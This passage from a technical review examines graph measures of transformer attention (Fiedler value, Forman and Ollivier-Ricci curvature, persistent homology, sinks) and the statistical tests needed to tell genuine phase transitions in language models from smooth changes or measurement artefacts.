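The *average shortest path* is the mean length of the shortest route between two tokens, usually with negative-logarithm distances. In the example it is 1.22. A threshold of 0.1 removes the longest edge, from "spring" to "in", and leaves no directed route between those tokens. The calculation then excludes that pair and the average falls to 0.93, so pruning a graph can make it look better connected. It is also unclear what a path of several edges means within one head, because a layer moves information by only one step. A chain of steps needs several layers, each with its own attention patterns.

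The *Fiedler value* measures how hard it is to split a graph in two. Let W be the symmetrised table and D the diagonal matrix of W's row sums. The matrix L = D − W is the graph Laplacian. Its smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and the second smallest is the Fiedler value. It is 0 if the graph has unconnected parts and rises as the links between parts get stronger. In the example it is 0.45.

High connectivity can come from either very even or very concentrated attention. With a causal mask, a head that spreads its attention evenly has a Fiedler value of exactly 0.5 at every length, and so does a head that attends only to the first token, because the first token links all the others. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) recommends reading the Fiedler value together with the entropy of all the eigenvalues, which is high when the connectivity comes from uniform attention.

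The Fiedler value also changes with grammar. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025) reports that changing a sentence from active to passive shifted the value more reliably than other syntactic changes, most clearly in layers 2 to 5. The English passive often adds two words, so such comparisons also need a correction for length.

Absolute values don't carry over between models. Noël used a cut-off on a related measure from the same graphs to separate valid proofs from invalid ones, with 94% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B. The same cut-off was right about half the time in three other models. The direction of the difference between valid and invalid proofs did carry over, which is a good reason to compare directions rather than raw numbers across models. Noël also found that a different measure worked best in Mistral-7B and attributed this to its sliding window,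 which hides tokens more than 4,096 positions back. But about four fifths of the proofs had fewer than 400 tokens, so the window can rarely have hidden anything. Some other feature of the model or its training is a likelier cause.

### Curvature

The most dramatic descriptions of attention are based on curvature. In ordinary geometry, *Ricci curvature* compares the surroundings of two nearby points. *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (2025) describes this as moving a small ball of mass from one point to the other and seeing how the ball is distorted. Curvature is positive on a sphere, zero on a flat plane and negative in *hyperbolic* space, which has more and more room further out, like a branching tree. In graphs, according to *The Graph Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023), groups in which nearly all nodes are joined to each other tend to have positive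 curvature, flat grids have zero curvature and trees have negative curvature. Some researchers therefore call an attention graph hyperbolic when its curvature is negative.

The word is only as good as the formula behind it. The simplest version of *Forman curvature* assigns to an edge between nodes *i* and *j* the number

F = 4 − d(i) − d(j),

where d is the number of edges at a node. In a complete graph, which joins every pair of nodes, each node has n − 1 edges, so every edge scores 6 − 2n. That is −14 with 10 tokens and −34 with 20. Doubling the length of a prompt makes its unpruned attention graph look far more "hyperbolic", whatever the prompt is about.

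A common refinement adds 3 to an edge's score for every triangle that contains the edge. *Mitigating Over-Smoothing and Over-Squashing using Augmentations of Forman-Ricci Curvature* (2023) uses this version. An edge in a complete graph belongs to n − 2 triangles, so its score becomes n, which is +10 with 10 tokens and +20 with 20. The same graphs now have strongly positive scores, which rise instead of fall as the prompt gets longer.

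The threshold matters as much as the formula. Here is what happens to the example as it rises, with directions ignored.

| Threshold | Edges | Density | Mean Forman curvature | The same, with triangles | Separate parts | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.00 | −2.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.83 | −1.2 | 2.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.67 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
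| 0.55 | 1 | 0.17 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 0 |

The simple curvature goes from negative to positive without any change in the prompt or the model. A prompt that made all the weights a little weaker could have a similar effect under a fixed threshold.

Kim and colleagues avoided a threshold by using a weighted formula for directed graphs. If token *u* attends to token *v*, and *w* stands for the negative logarithm of an attention weight, the curvature of the edge is

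F(u,v) = 2 − √w(u,v) · (Σ 1/√w over edges into u + Σ 1/√w over edges out of v).

For the edge from "in" to "melts", *w* is 1.20. One edge enters "in" from "spring" (*w* = 2.66), and one leaves "melts" for "Snow" (*w* = 0.51). The curvature is 2 − 1.10 × (0.61 + 1.40), or about −0.21. It falls when the edge weakens or its neighbours get stronger, so a low value can indicate a bottleneck. The idea that bottlenecks have negative curvature comes from research on neural networks that pass messages along a given graph, such as *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature* (2021).

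A negative value doesn't prove there is a bottleneck, because the sign also depends on how many neighbours an edge has, as Kim and colleagues point out. If all the distances are equal and the two sums have *k* terms in total, the curvature is 2 − k. The average over all edges of an unpruned causal graph is then −3.3 for 10 tokens and −10 for 20. Using directed edges weakens the effect of length but doesn't remove it. Later tokens also change the curvature of earlier edges, by adding new edges into the tokens those edges start from. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues cut the graph off at the end of each reasoning step before measuring that step.

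The choice of *w* also matters. If *w* were the raw attention weight instead of its logarithm, a weight of one millionth would contribute a thousand times as much to the sums as a weight of 1, so the connections a head uses least would dominate. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses a different Forman formula with raw weights, and the least-used connections dominate there too. Its final detector doesn't use the curvature of single edges, partly because including it would make the features depend on sentence length. The detector relies mainly on row entropy and on the total attention that an edge's two tokens give to other tokens, which cannot exceed 2 at any sentence length.

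Published curvatures are comparable only if they come from the same formula. *Logic as a Hyperbolic Actuator* (Pender, 2026), which compares logical prompts with ordinary ones, reports baseline values of about 50 to 70, but neither the simple formula nor Kim and colleagues' formula can give an edge a curvature above 2.

There is some evidence that curvature contains information that simpler measures miss. Kim and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to find the first mistake in solutions to mathematics problems. The classifier that reads every token of a step gained the most. It scored 0.293 on its own, 0.310 with entropy, concentration and first-token attention added, and 0.347 with curvature. The other three gained 0.02 or less, and Kim and colleagues did not run a significance test comparing curvature directly with the simpler measures.

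*Ollivier-Ricci curvature* is closer to the picture of moving a ball of mass. It is

κ(i,j) = 1 − T(i,j)/d(i,j),

where d is the distance between two nodes and T is the least total cost (amount times distance) of rearranging the mass around one node into the mass around the other. A row of attention weights can serve as the mass. If every pair of tokens counts as one step apart, T is simply the share of attention that the two rows place differently. For "in" and "spring" that is 0.23, so the curvature is 0.77.

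If attention is even, any two tokens are one step apart and there is no mask, every edge has a curvature of 1. The mask makes the rows differ in length and lowers the average to 0.5, however long the prompt is. An attention sink raises curvature again. If two tokens both give 95% of their attention to the first token, the curvature between them is at least 0.95, however they distribute the rest. The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation, since each edge needs its own transport calculation and a pattern for 1,000 tokens has about half a million edges. Kim and colleagues chose Forman's version for this reason. The two kinds of curvature tend to agree in many real-world networks, but this offers little reassurance for unpruned attention graphs, where simple Forman curvature depends only on prompt length.

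### Counting parts and loops at every threshold

*Persistent homology* avoids choosing a threshold by using all of them. At each threshold one counts the separate parts of the graph, written β₀, and its independent loops, β₁. For a graph with E edges and V nodes,

β₁ = E − V + β₀.

In the table above, the example has three loops when all six edges are present (6 − 4 + 1 = 3) and none once the threshold reaches 0.4.

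A *barcode* records the thresholds at which each feature appears and disappears. At a threshold of 1, the example's four tokens are separate. "Snow" and "melts" join when the threshold falls to 0.60, "spring" joins them at 0.53 and "in" at 0.50. The three parts that disappear have lifetimes of one minus these weights, or 0.40, 0.47 and 0.50, which sum to 1.37. A small sum means that a few strong links connect all the tokens.

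Kushnareva and colleagues used such features of BERT's attention to distinguish human writing from text generated by GPT-2 and similar models. The sum of lifetimes alone gave 82% accuracy on one collection of web texts. Attention was more even in generated texts than in human texts, where it was more concentrated on the strongest links that connect all the tokens. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (2024) later applied the method to program code.

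These counts also depend on text length. With all edges present, a causal graph has 36 independent loops for 10 tokens and 171 for 20. The sum of lifetimes also grows, because each extra token adds another bar. Kushnareva and colleagues limited this problem by cutting their texts to at most 128 tokens. In their tests, the features were sensitive to sentence length and the depth of the syntax tree, but much less to meaning. So if two prompts differ in these counts, a difference in sentence structure is the first explanation to rule out.

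### Sinks, tokens and controls

The next table applies several measures to two artificial heads whose behaviour never depends on the prompt. One spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens, and the other attends only to the first token. (For the second head, the tiny remaining weights are ignored.)

| Measure | Even, 10 tokens | Even, 20 tokens | First token only, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
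| Mean row entropy | 1.51 | 2.12 | 0 |
| Density | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average shortest path | 1.93 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Fiedler value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Simple Forman curvature | −14 | −34 | −16 |
| Forman curvature with triangles | 10 | 20 | −16 |
| Ollivier-Ricci curvature (one step per pair) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Real models have many heads like the second one. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) examined four BLOOM models and counted a head as collapsed if, averaged over all rows, it gave more than half of its attention to the first token. Between 31% and 44% of heads were collapsed. Most heads gave the first token either almost none of their attention or more than 80% of it. The classification was stable from prompt to prompt, so it depended more on the model's weights than on the input. Schallon attributes the collapse to BLOOM's penalty on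 attention to distant tokens, which he describes as steepest in these heads. By his formula, however, the penalty is mildest there, at about 0.004 per position compared with 0.71 in the first head of a 16-head model. Presumably, these heads can attend to a distant first token only because the penalty is mild.

Sinks distort comparisons in two ways. When researchers average over all heads, those that have collapsed onto a sink dilute any effect of the prompt. When a sink's strength varies, that variation can dominate the other measures. Suppose a token can attend to 1,000 tokens, with 95% of its attention on the first and the rest spread evenly. If the first token's share falls to 90%, row entropy nearly doubles, from 0.54 to 1.02, even though the remaining attention is still spread evenly.

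The usual control, which Bao and colleagues applied, is to delete the special token that marks the start of the text and rescale each row so that it sums to one again. If the sink receives 95% of the attention, rescaling multiplies the other weights by 20, which magnifies differences that may hardly affect the head's output. Reporting the sink's share separately, next to the rescaled measures, is better. The first token also needs to be checked, because some models receive no special start token, and the sink is then the first word of the prompt.

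The causal mask creates a mild sink even without training, because every later token can attend to the first token, while only the last token can attend to itself. If each token in a 1,000-token prompt spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token receives about 7.5 units of attention in total and the last receives 0.001. To show that a prompt turns an early token into a hub, researchers should therefore use this uneven profile as the baseline or compare tokens at the same position.

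The same text can produce graphs of different sizes, depending on the tokeniser. Bao and colleagues wrote their sequences as three-digit numbers separated by commas, because the Llama 3 tokenisers treat each such number as one token. Fifty numbers and their commas then give 100 tokens. Gemma 4 splits numbers into digits, so the same text would give 200. A prompt with unusual symbols or rare words may also have more tokens than an ordinary prompt with the same number of words. To control for this, researchers can match prompts by token count separately for each model, or merge the pieces of a word into one node.

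Shuffling is a more general control. When Bao and colleagues shuffled the numbers in their sequences, keeping the vocabulary and length the same, the differences between simple and complex sequences shrank substantially. This makes it much more likely that the measures had responded to the order of the numbers and not just to which numbers were present. One can also shuffle the attention weights within each row, leaving the sink and the diagonal in place. This preserves every row's entropy but destroys the information about which token attends to which. If a difference in curvature between two prompts survives this shuffle, it adds no information beyond the row entropies.

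### A jump at the first layer

*Geometric Phase Transitions in Transformers*, a 2025 preprint, shows how much the result depends on the choice of test. It reports that transformers convert word vectors "instantly" from Euclidean (flat) to hyperbolic geometry. Before the first attention layer, 0% of the measurements violate what it calls the reverse triangle inequality, and after that layer 100% do. A second quantity, δ divided by the average distance, rises from 0.0000 to 0.043. The models tested include BERT and GPT-2.

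The triangle test cannot support this conclusion. Under the ordinary triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. This is part of the definition of distance, so it holds in both flat and hyperbolic space. The term "reverse triangle inequality" usually means a consequence of this rule, that the difference between two sides of a triangle is at most the third side, which also holds in both spaces. Physicists use the same term for the opposite rule in spacetime, where the detour is never longer than the direct route. Flat and hyperbolic triangles both violate that rule unless the three points lie on a line. Under either meaning, a switch from 0% to 100% suggests that the method of calculating distances changed or that the points started in some special arrangement.

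If δ has its usual meaning, the second quantity changes in the wrong direction. In that sense, δ is Gromov's measure of how far a set of distances departs from those in a tree, the model case of hyperbolic geometry. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. δ is half the difference between the two largest sums. It is 0 for a tree. For the corners of a flat square with sides of length 1, it is 0.41, or 0.36 of the average distance. So a ratio of 0.0000 does not indicate flatness, and a rise to 0.043 is a move away from a tree. Four points at equal distances from each other also have a δ of 0, and vectors with hundreds of entries are often nearly the same distance apart.

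The preprint also calculated distances with the formula for the Poincaré ball, a standard model of hyperbolic space, which gives hyperbolic distances for any points. Its flat starting point also conflicts with other measurements. *HELM* (He, Anand and colleagues, 2025) estimated the Ricci curvature of token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, in several ordinary language models. The curvature varied widely and was negative for the vast majority of tokens.

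Even a sound test would not have settled whether prompting causes phase transitions in attention patterns. Before the first attention layer, a token's vector depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. Context can first affect the vectors at that layer, so they must change there in some way for every prompt, logical or not. The preprint compares layers, not prompts, and measures hidden states, so it has the same limits as the studies of depth discussed earlier.

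## How can a sudden jump be told from a steep but smooth change?

The only test that can separate a phase transition from a steep crossover is to repeat the measurement at several prompt lengths and see whether the change keeps getting narrower. Physicists also look for a break in a curve, a peak in the fluctuations, a split between two kinds of outcome or a dependence on past conditions. These tests are quicker and worth running first, but a smooth change can pass any of them.

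The tests need some adapting for transformers because they rely on natural fluctuations. Water at a fixed temperature passes through countless arrangements of its molecules, and physicists calculate statistics over those arrangements. A transformer that reads the same prompt twice produces the same attention pattern, apart from rounding errors. The experimenter therefore has to create the variation by writing many prompts that share one setting of the control parameter but differ in wording.

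### Curves and break points

The weakest test fits a step and a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the same measurements and compares how well they fit. Suppose an experimenter raises the share of examples that follow a rule by 10 percentage points at a time, and the order parameter is at its low level when the share is 40% and at its high level when it is 50%. A logistic curve centred on 45% that climbs from 10% to 90% of its height over 5 points would be at 1% of its height when the share is 40% and 99% when it is 50%. With a little measurement error, it would fit as well as a step. A step is a logistic curve of zero width, so measurements can only put an upper limit on the width, and that limit is roughly the spacing between the shares tested.

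Telling a jump from a steep curve requires varying the control parameter in finer steps, using longer prompts or blended input vectors. Because a network responds smoothly to blending, a fine enough series always shows a curve. The useful result of the fit is therefore the width of the change, which is needed for the comparison across prompt lengths. Each series of prompts should be fitted separately, because if every series jumps at a slightly different setting, their average rises smoothly and hides the jumps.

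*Change-point detection* looks for the location of a break. The simplest version tries every way of cutting the series in two, fits a constant to each part and keeps the cut with the smallest error. It finds a cut even when there is no jump. For a straight line, a cut in the middle accounts for three quarters of the variance, so a good fit is weak evidence of a jump unless a smooth curve fits worse. In the *Supplementary Information for PhasePilot*, Cao, Li and colleagues compared this method with one that looks for the steepest part of the curve, using a model's accuracy as the number of examples in the prompt rose. The steepest-part method put the threshold at 8.0 examples (95% interval 6.5 to 9.8) and change-point detection put it at 7.5 (5.1 to 11.0). However, their accuracy curves covered only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples. There was a single measurement between 4 and 16, so any more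 exact location comes from interpolation.

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, developed a method that needs no order parameter. For every possible border between settings, they pool the texts that a model generates at a few settings on each side. They calculate how well an ideal classifier could tell which side a text came from, on a scale from 0 (pure guessing) to 1 (always right). A peak marks a candidate transition. In one test, they asked models whether a number was larger than 42 and varied the number. The score peaked at 42 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and stayed flat for models without instruction training. But any model that answers correctly has to switch its answer between 42 and 43, and there is no whole number between them at which to check for a gradual change. The height of the peak cannot reveal a discontinuity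 either, because for closely spaced settings the score depends only on how fast the output distribution changes, so a steep but smooth change also produces a peak.

Two of their results are warnings for studies of attention. When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because the tokeniser writes numbers below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 on as two. An attention graph would gain a node at that point. In a series of training steps, some peaks came from a single step at which the output changed and then changed back. One oddly worded prompt could do the same in a prompt series. Comparing the settings just before and just after the peak exposes such outliers.

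### Peaks in variance and two-peaked distributions

Near a critical point, physical systems fluctuate strongly, so physicists look for a peak in the variance. The equivalent test for a prompt series is to calculate the variance of the order parameter over many prompts at each setting. Whole prompts give enough resolution if several settings fall within the range where the change occurs.

An ordinary softmax weight also produces a peak in variance. If the score gap of the favoured token differs slightly from prompt to prompt, the variance of its weight *w* is proportional to (w(1 − w))², which is about eight times as large at w = 0.5 as at w = 0.9. The test is whether the peak grows with the size of the system. To check this, one can average some quantity over N tokens and multiply the variance of that average by N. The product stays constant as N grows if the tokens vary independently, but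 increases in proportion to N if they all rise and fall together. At a critical point it also grows without limit, though often more slowly.

A two-peaked distribution is better evidence, at least for a first-order transition. Near the border, nearly every case should be in one phase or the other. An experimenter would write perhaps a hundred prompts at the setting where the change is half complete and plot how often each value of the order parameter occurs. This needs only one setting, but it must be close to the midpoint, which a coarse series may miss.

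Softmax alone can also produce this result. Suppose the score gaps at the midpoint follow a single broad bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The favoured token's weight is then below 0.1 or above 0.9 in 46% of prompts and between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 11%, so the weights have two peaks even though the score gaps have one. Plotting the score gaps before softmax is applied avoids this artifact. If they also have two peaks, the next step is to rule out that the prompts themselves come in two kinds.

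A two-peaked distribution can also mislead anyone who measures only one case per setting. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a 2025 paper on small models that learn addition, varied the random seed used to start training. At many model sizes, performance on longer sums fell into a high cluster and a low one. Depending on which cluster each run landed in, the models improved smoothly with size for some seeds and seemed to improve suddenly for others. Testing only one prompt per setting carries the same risk.

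The phase diagram of Song and colleagues contains a "coexistence band", in which the hidden states of trained and untrained networks overlap. The band comes from pooling these two groups, not from observing many cases at one setting, so it differs from the coexistence of ice and water. Song and colleagues expect the band to narrow in deeper networks but have not tested this. They also measured an inertia coefficient, which is how much of one layer's movement carries over into the next. It was about 0.29 for untrained networks and about 0 for trained ones. In Pythia-1.4B, it dropped during the same training interval in which the hidden states moved into the central region. A measurement artefact is less likely because both quantities changed together. The coefficient was also needed to classify the untrained network correctly, because its deep-layer states happened to lie in the central region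 too.

### Reversing the control parameter

Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C as it cools, but ice melts at 0 °C as it warms. This dependence on history, called *hysteresis*, is typical of first-order transitions. A test for hysteresis is to raise the control parameter, lower it again and see whether the system switches back at a different point.

A transformer starts afresh with each prompt, so running separate prompts in a different order cannot reveal hysteresis. The reversal has to happen within a single context. One context could begin with 100 examples of rule A and continue with examples of rule B, and another could do the opposite. Adding one whole example at a time gives fine enough steps for this test. The experimenter would then compare attention at the points where the two contexts contain equal numbers of A and B examples.

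A gap between the two contexts doesn't prove that the change is sudden, because a head that gives more weight to recent examples would also produce a gap. If the head averages over the last 20 examples, it lags by a fixed number of examples, so the gap becomes a smaller fraction of the context as the context grows. A gap that stays the same fraction of the context is harder to explain this way.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) applied the idea to training. It varied β, a setting of a method for training models on human preferences, and reported sharp changes and path-dependent outcomes in Mistral-7B. Its working definition of a phase transition includes path dependence, but it explicitly makes no claim about critical exponents or the other consequences of the strict definition.

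### Comparing different sizes

Physicists call the comparison across sizes *finite-size scaling*. A prompt series needs at least three lengths, all within the range the model was trained on, because attention can change beyond that range for other reasons.

How fast the width should shrink depends on the kind of transition. As n grows from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, a width proportional to 1/n shrinks 16-fold, and one proportional to 1/√n shrinks fourfold. A width proportional to 1/log n, as in the simplest softmax model, shrinks by a factor of only 1.4. Such slow narrowing is easy to miss, so an experimenter could mistake a transition for a crossover.

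Two further checks make the test more demanding. If x is the control parameter and x_c its critical value, then plotting the order parameter against (x − x_c)·nᵃ, with the right exponent *a*, should make the curves for all lengths fall on top of one another. Physicists call this a data collapse. The second check uses the *Binder parameter*,

1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where *m* is an order parameter that is symmetric around zero and the angle brackets denote averages. It is 0 if *m* follows a bell curve and 2/3 if *m* always takes one of two opposite values. At a continuous transition, the curves for different sizes cross near the critical point. Attention weights are not symmetric around zero, so this formula would need adjusting.

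*Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) shows the full procedure on a toy language generated by a random grammar, without a neural network. It plots the order parameter, its fluctuations and the Binder parameter for several system sizes, together with a scaling plot. It finds a critical temperature for some settings of the grammar and no transition for others.

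### Experiments with sampling temperature

Most physics-style tests on real language models vary the *sampling temperature* T. The model's last layer gives every possible next token a score. The program divides the scores by T, converts them into probabilities with softmax, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. It nearly always picks the top-scoring token at low T and can pick almost any token at high T. Because T acts after the last layer, it doesn't change the attention patterns for a given text. It can affect attention only by changing the text that the model writes and then reads. The studies below measure that text, and one also measures hidden states, but none measures attention.

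Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, come closest to finite-size scaling. They generated 10,000 texts for each temperature and length with Pythia-160M, starting from an empty prompt, and replaced each word with its part of speech. Their main measure is N times the variance of the share of proper nouns in a text of N words, the same product as above. This product grew in proportion to N below a temperature of about 1, but levelled off as N increased at higher temperatures. The texts repeated endlessly at low temperatures, which kept distant words correlated, and were gibberish at high temperatures. At T = 1, the correlation between two words fell as a power of the distance between them, with an exponent of about 0.2. Larger Pythia models, models of five other languages and a cruder coding of the text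 (space or no space) gave similar results.

Power laws are a classic sign of a critical point, but they can have other causes. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, generated texts from an artificial grammar in which every sentence is a branching tree with the tokens at its tips. They calculated the next-token probabilities exactly, without a trained model, and rescaled them with a temperature. The mutual information between tokens followed a power law at every temperature they tested, and the exponent changed smoothly with temperature.

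A simplified tree shows why. Suppose that correlation falls by a factor q for each branch on the path between two tokens. In a binary tree, tokens at a distance r are about 2·log₂ r branches apart, so their correlation is q^(2·log₂ r). This equals r^(2·log₂ q), which is a power law for any q between 0 and 1. The product that Nakaishi and colleagues measured would then grow without limit as the text gets longer whenever q is above 0.71. But with q = 0.9, doubling the length of the text would multiply the product by about 1.6, not 2. Growth alone therefore doesn't establish an ordered phase. Nakaishi and colleagues base their case on growth in proportion to length and on correlations that stop falling with distance. Kühn and Rosenow do not rule out a transition in real models.

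Other studies place the change at different temperatures. Using Pythia-70M and one prompt, Arnold and colleagues found peaks at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. The lower peak separates a "frozen" range from a sensible one, and the upper peak separates the sensible range from a random one. They say the upper change is perhaps better described as a crossover. It also appeared in a model that draws words by their overall frequency, without interaction between words, so it doesn't require collective behaviour.

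Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, added up the similarities between the token vectors of generated texts, a sum they call an energy. In six Qwen2.5 models, the energy rose until the temperature reached about 1.2, where the curve bent sharply. They interpret this bend as a second-order transition. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, measured fluctuations of the token vectors in the newer Qwen3 models and found a peak near a temperature of 1.4. They report that the fluctuations diverge there with an exponent of about 0.1. That would be a very weak divergence, since coming ten times closer to the critical temperature would raise the fluctuations by only 26%. They also report that the signal converges as the texts get longer. If this includes the height of the peak,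 it counts against a true divergence, in which the peak should keep growing with text length.

Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, sorted 12,000 texts from 11 models into repetitive and non-repetitive. The non-repetitive share passed one half at a temperature between 0.43 and 0.56, depending on the model, and reached 93% at T = 1. They also report that entropy peaks at this crossing, but their formula gives a peak wherever a share passes one half, whether the change is sudden or gradual. In the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B, they found a direction along which a text's average position predicted how repetitive the text was, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over all temperatures and 0.57 after they removed the effect of temperature. Pushing the hidden states along this direction made the text more repetitive.

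| Study | Quantity | Length of texts | Temperature of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Correlation between parts of speech | Several lengths | About 1 |
| Arnold and colleagues | Distance between output distributions | 10 tokens | About 0.02 and 0.5 |
| Sun and Haghighat | Similarity of token vectors | 1,024 tokens | About 1.2 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Fluctuations of token vectors | 100 to 500 tokens | About 1.4 |
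| Johnson and colleagues | Share of non-repetitive texts | Up to 300 tokens | 0.43 to 0.56 |

The models and prompts differ, so these temperatures need not agree. But a single transition should appear at the same temperature in every suitable measure of the same model, and nobody has yet shown this. Nakaishi and colleagues have the most convincing result, because it concerns growth with length and not just a steep curve.

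### Scores that turn slopes into steps

A jump can also come from the way researchers score the results. The best-known case concerns "emergent abilities", which large language models seemed to acquire suddenly as they got bigger. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the score rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. With ten digits, the score is 0.1% at p = 0.5 and 0.6% at p = 0.6, which a test of 100 questions would usually record as zero, but it reaches 35% at p = 0.9.

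More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was smooth. A hard threshold can make a smooth change look even more abrupt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises with the logarithm of model size, while the benchmark reports only whether that score exceeds a fixed value. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 even though the hidden score rises smoothly.

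Later work showed that the choice of score doesn't explain every apparent jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted results against the training loss and found the same tipping point with accuracy and with two continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked for simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures during training. Using several measures is a sensible precaution, but measures of the same text are not independent evidence.

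*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for jumps. Four models of increasing size with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below their cut-off, although the last step looks like a jump. But neither the statistic nor this objection takes into account how much the models differ in size. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The last step is a 26-fold increase, while the first two are about four- and fivefold, so even a smooth curve can rise a long way between the last two models.

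Attention research has its own all-or-nothing measures, such as the number of edges above a threshold, the token that receives the most attention, and the number of heads that give the first token more than half of their attention. If the first token's share rises from 49% to 51% in every head, the last measure goes from no heads to all of them. A study that reports a jump in such a measure should also show the attention weights, and preferably the scores before softmax.

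### Counting samples and tests

A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 rows of attention per head, but not 1,000 independent samples. The rows share a topic, a style and most of the tokens they attend to. Suppose an experiment has 10 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, and two rows from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1. The 10,000 rows then contain only as much information about the average as

10,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 99

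independent ones. An analysis that treats them as independent makes the error bars about ten times too narrow, and small differences between prompts look like firm results. One solution is to resample whole prompts when calculating error bars. Johnson and colleagues did the equivalent for generated text. They resampled random seeds, keeping all the texts from each seed together.

Running many tests also produces false positives. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. Four measures per head, such as row entropy, effective rank, curvature and the share of the first token, give 576 tests. If the prompts make no difference, about 29 of these tests (5%) will still be significant at the 5% level. If the experimenter also tries all 19 possible break points in a series of 20 settings, there will be 10,944 tests and about 547 false positives.

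The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, 576, so a head needs a p-value below 0.00009. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real effects. A milder method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no larger than its rank times 0.05/576. That result and all those before it count as significant.

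Attention heads are not independent, since they read the same hidden states. False positives therefore tend to come in groups, and one unusual prompt can make dozens of heads appear to switch at the same setting, which looks just like a collective reorganisation. To guard against this, the experimenter can reassign whole prompts to settings at random many times, record the largest effect in any head each time, and accept only observed effects larger than nearly all of those.

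In a famous brain scan of a dead salmon, uncorrected tests found apparent brain activity. *Go Figure* (2025) points out that the lesson was to correct for multiple comparisons, not that brain scans are worthless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning to neural networks. Several common methods for explaining these networks give plausible results even when the weights are random, so the paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For a prompt series, one such test is to run the same prompts through an untrained copy of the model. If attention in the copy jumps at the same setting, the likely cause is the tokens, the mask or the method of measurement, not anything the model has learned.

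## Do logical prompts put attention into a different geometry?

Logical prompts may well change the attention patterns of some heads, but nobody has shown that they cause a phase transition or that the new patterns are hyperbolic. Matthew Pender's 2026 preprint *Logic as a Hyperbolic Actuator* makes the most direct case for both claims, using the small language model GPT-2. In a follow-up that year, Pender again found a difference between logical and other prompts, this time in two models, but withdrew the idea that logic makes attention collapse into a sparse hyperbolic tree.

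### An idea from neuroscience

The claim grew out of a hypothesis about the brain. *Dynamic Curvature Adaptation* (Pender, 2026) proposes that the cortex has a latent tree-like geometry, which it uses only when a task requires it. Trees have negative curvature, and Pender argues that routing signals along them saves energy when the brain combines information across many levels.

The proposed switch consists of inhibitory neurons. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, receive some of their input on a long branch far from the cell body. Somatostatin (SST) interneurons inhibit this branch, which weakens its influence on the cell. Vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP) interneurons inhibit the SST interneurons, which strengthens the branch's influence. Pender uses a conductance ratio, γ, to describe how strongly the branch is coupled to the cell body.

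In simulations on random branching trees, raising γ took the curvature sharply from about zero to negative values. Here γ is a true control parameter, and Pender compared trees of depth 3, 5 and 7. Pender calls the transition "scale-invariant" across these depths and presents this as a strength. Under the strict definition it is a weakness, because a curve that keeps its shape at every size describes a crossover, unless it begins to narrow in larger trees.

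Pender also rewired the trees at random, keeping the number of connections at each node the same, and the curvature still became negative. Pender concludes that this change depends on the connections available locally, not on the overall arrangement. This makes negative curvature poor evidence of a hierarchy in a brain or an attention graph, because randomly rewired trees have it too.

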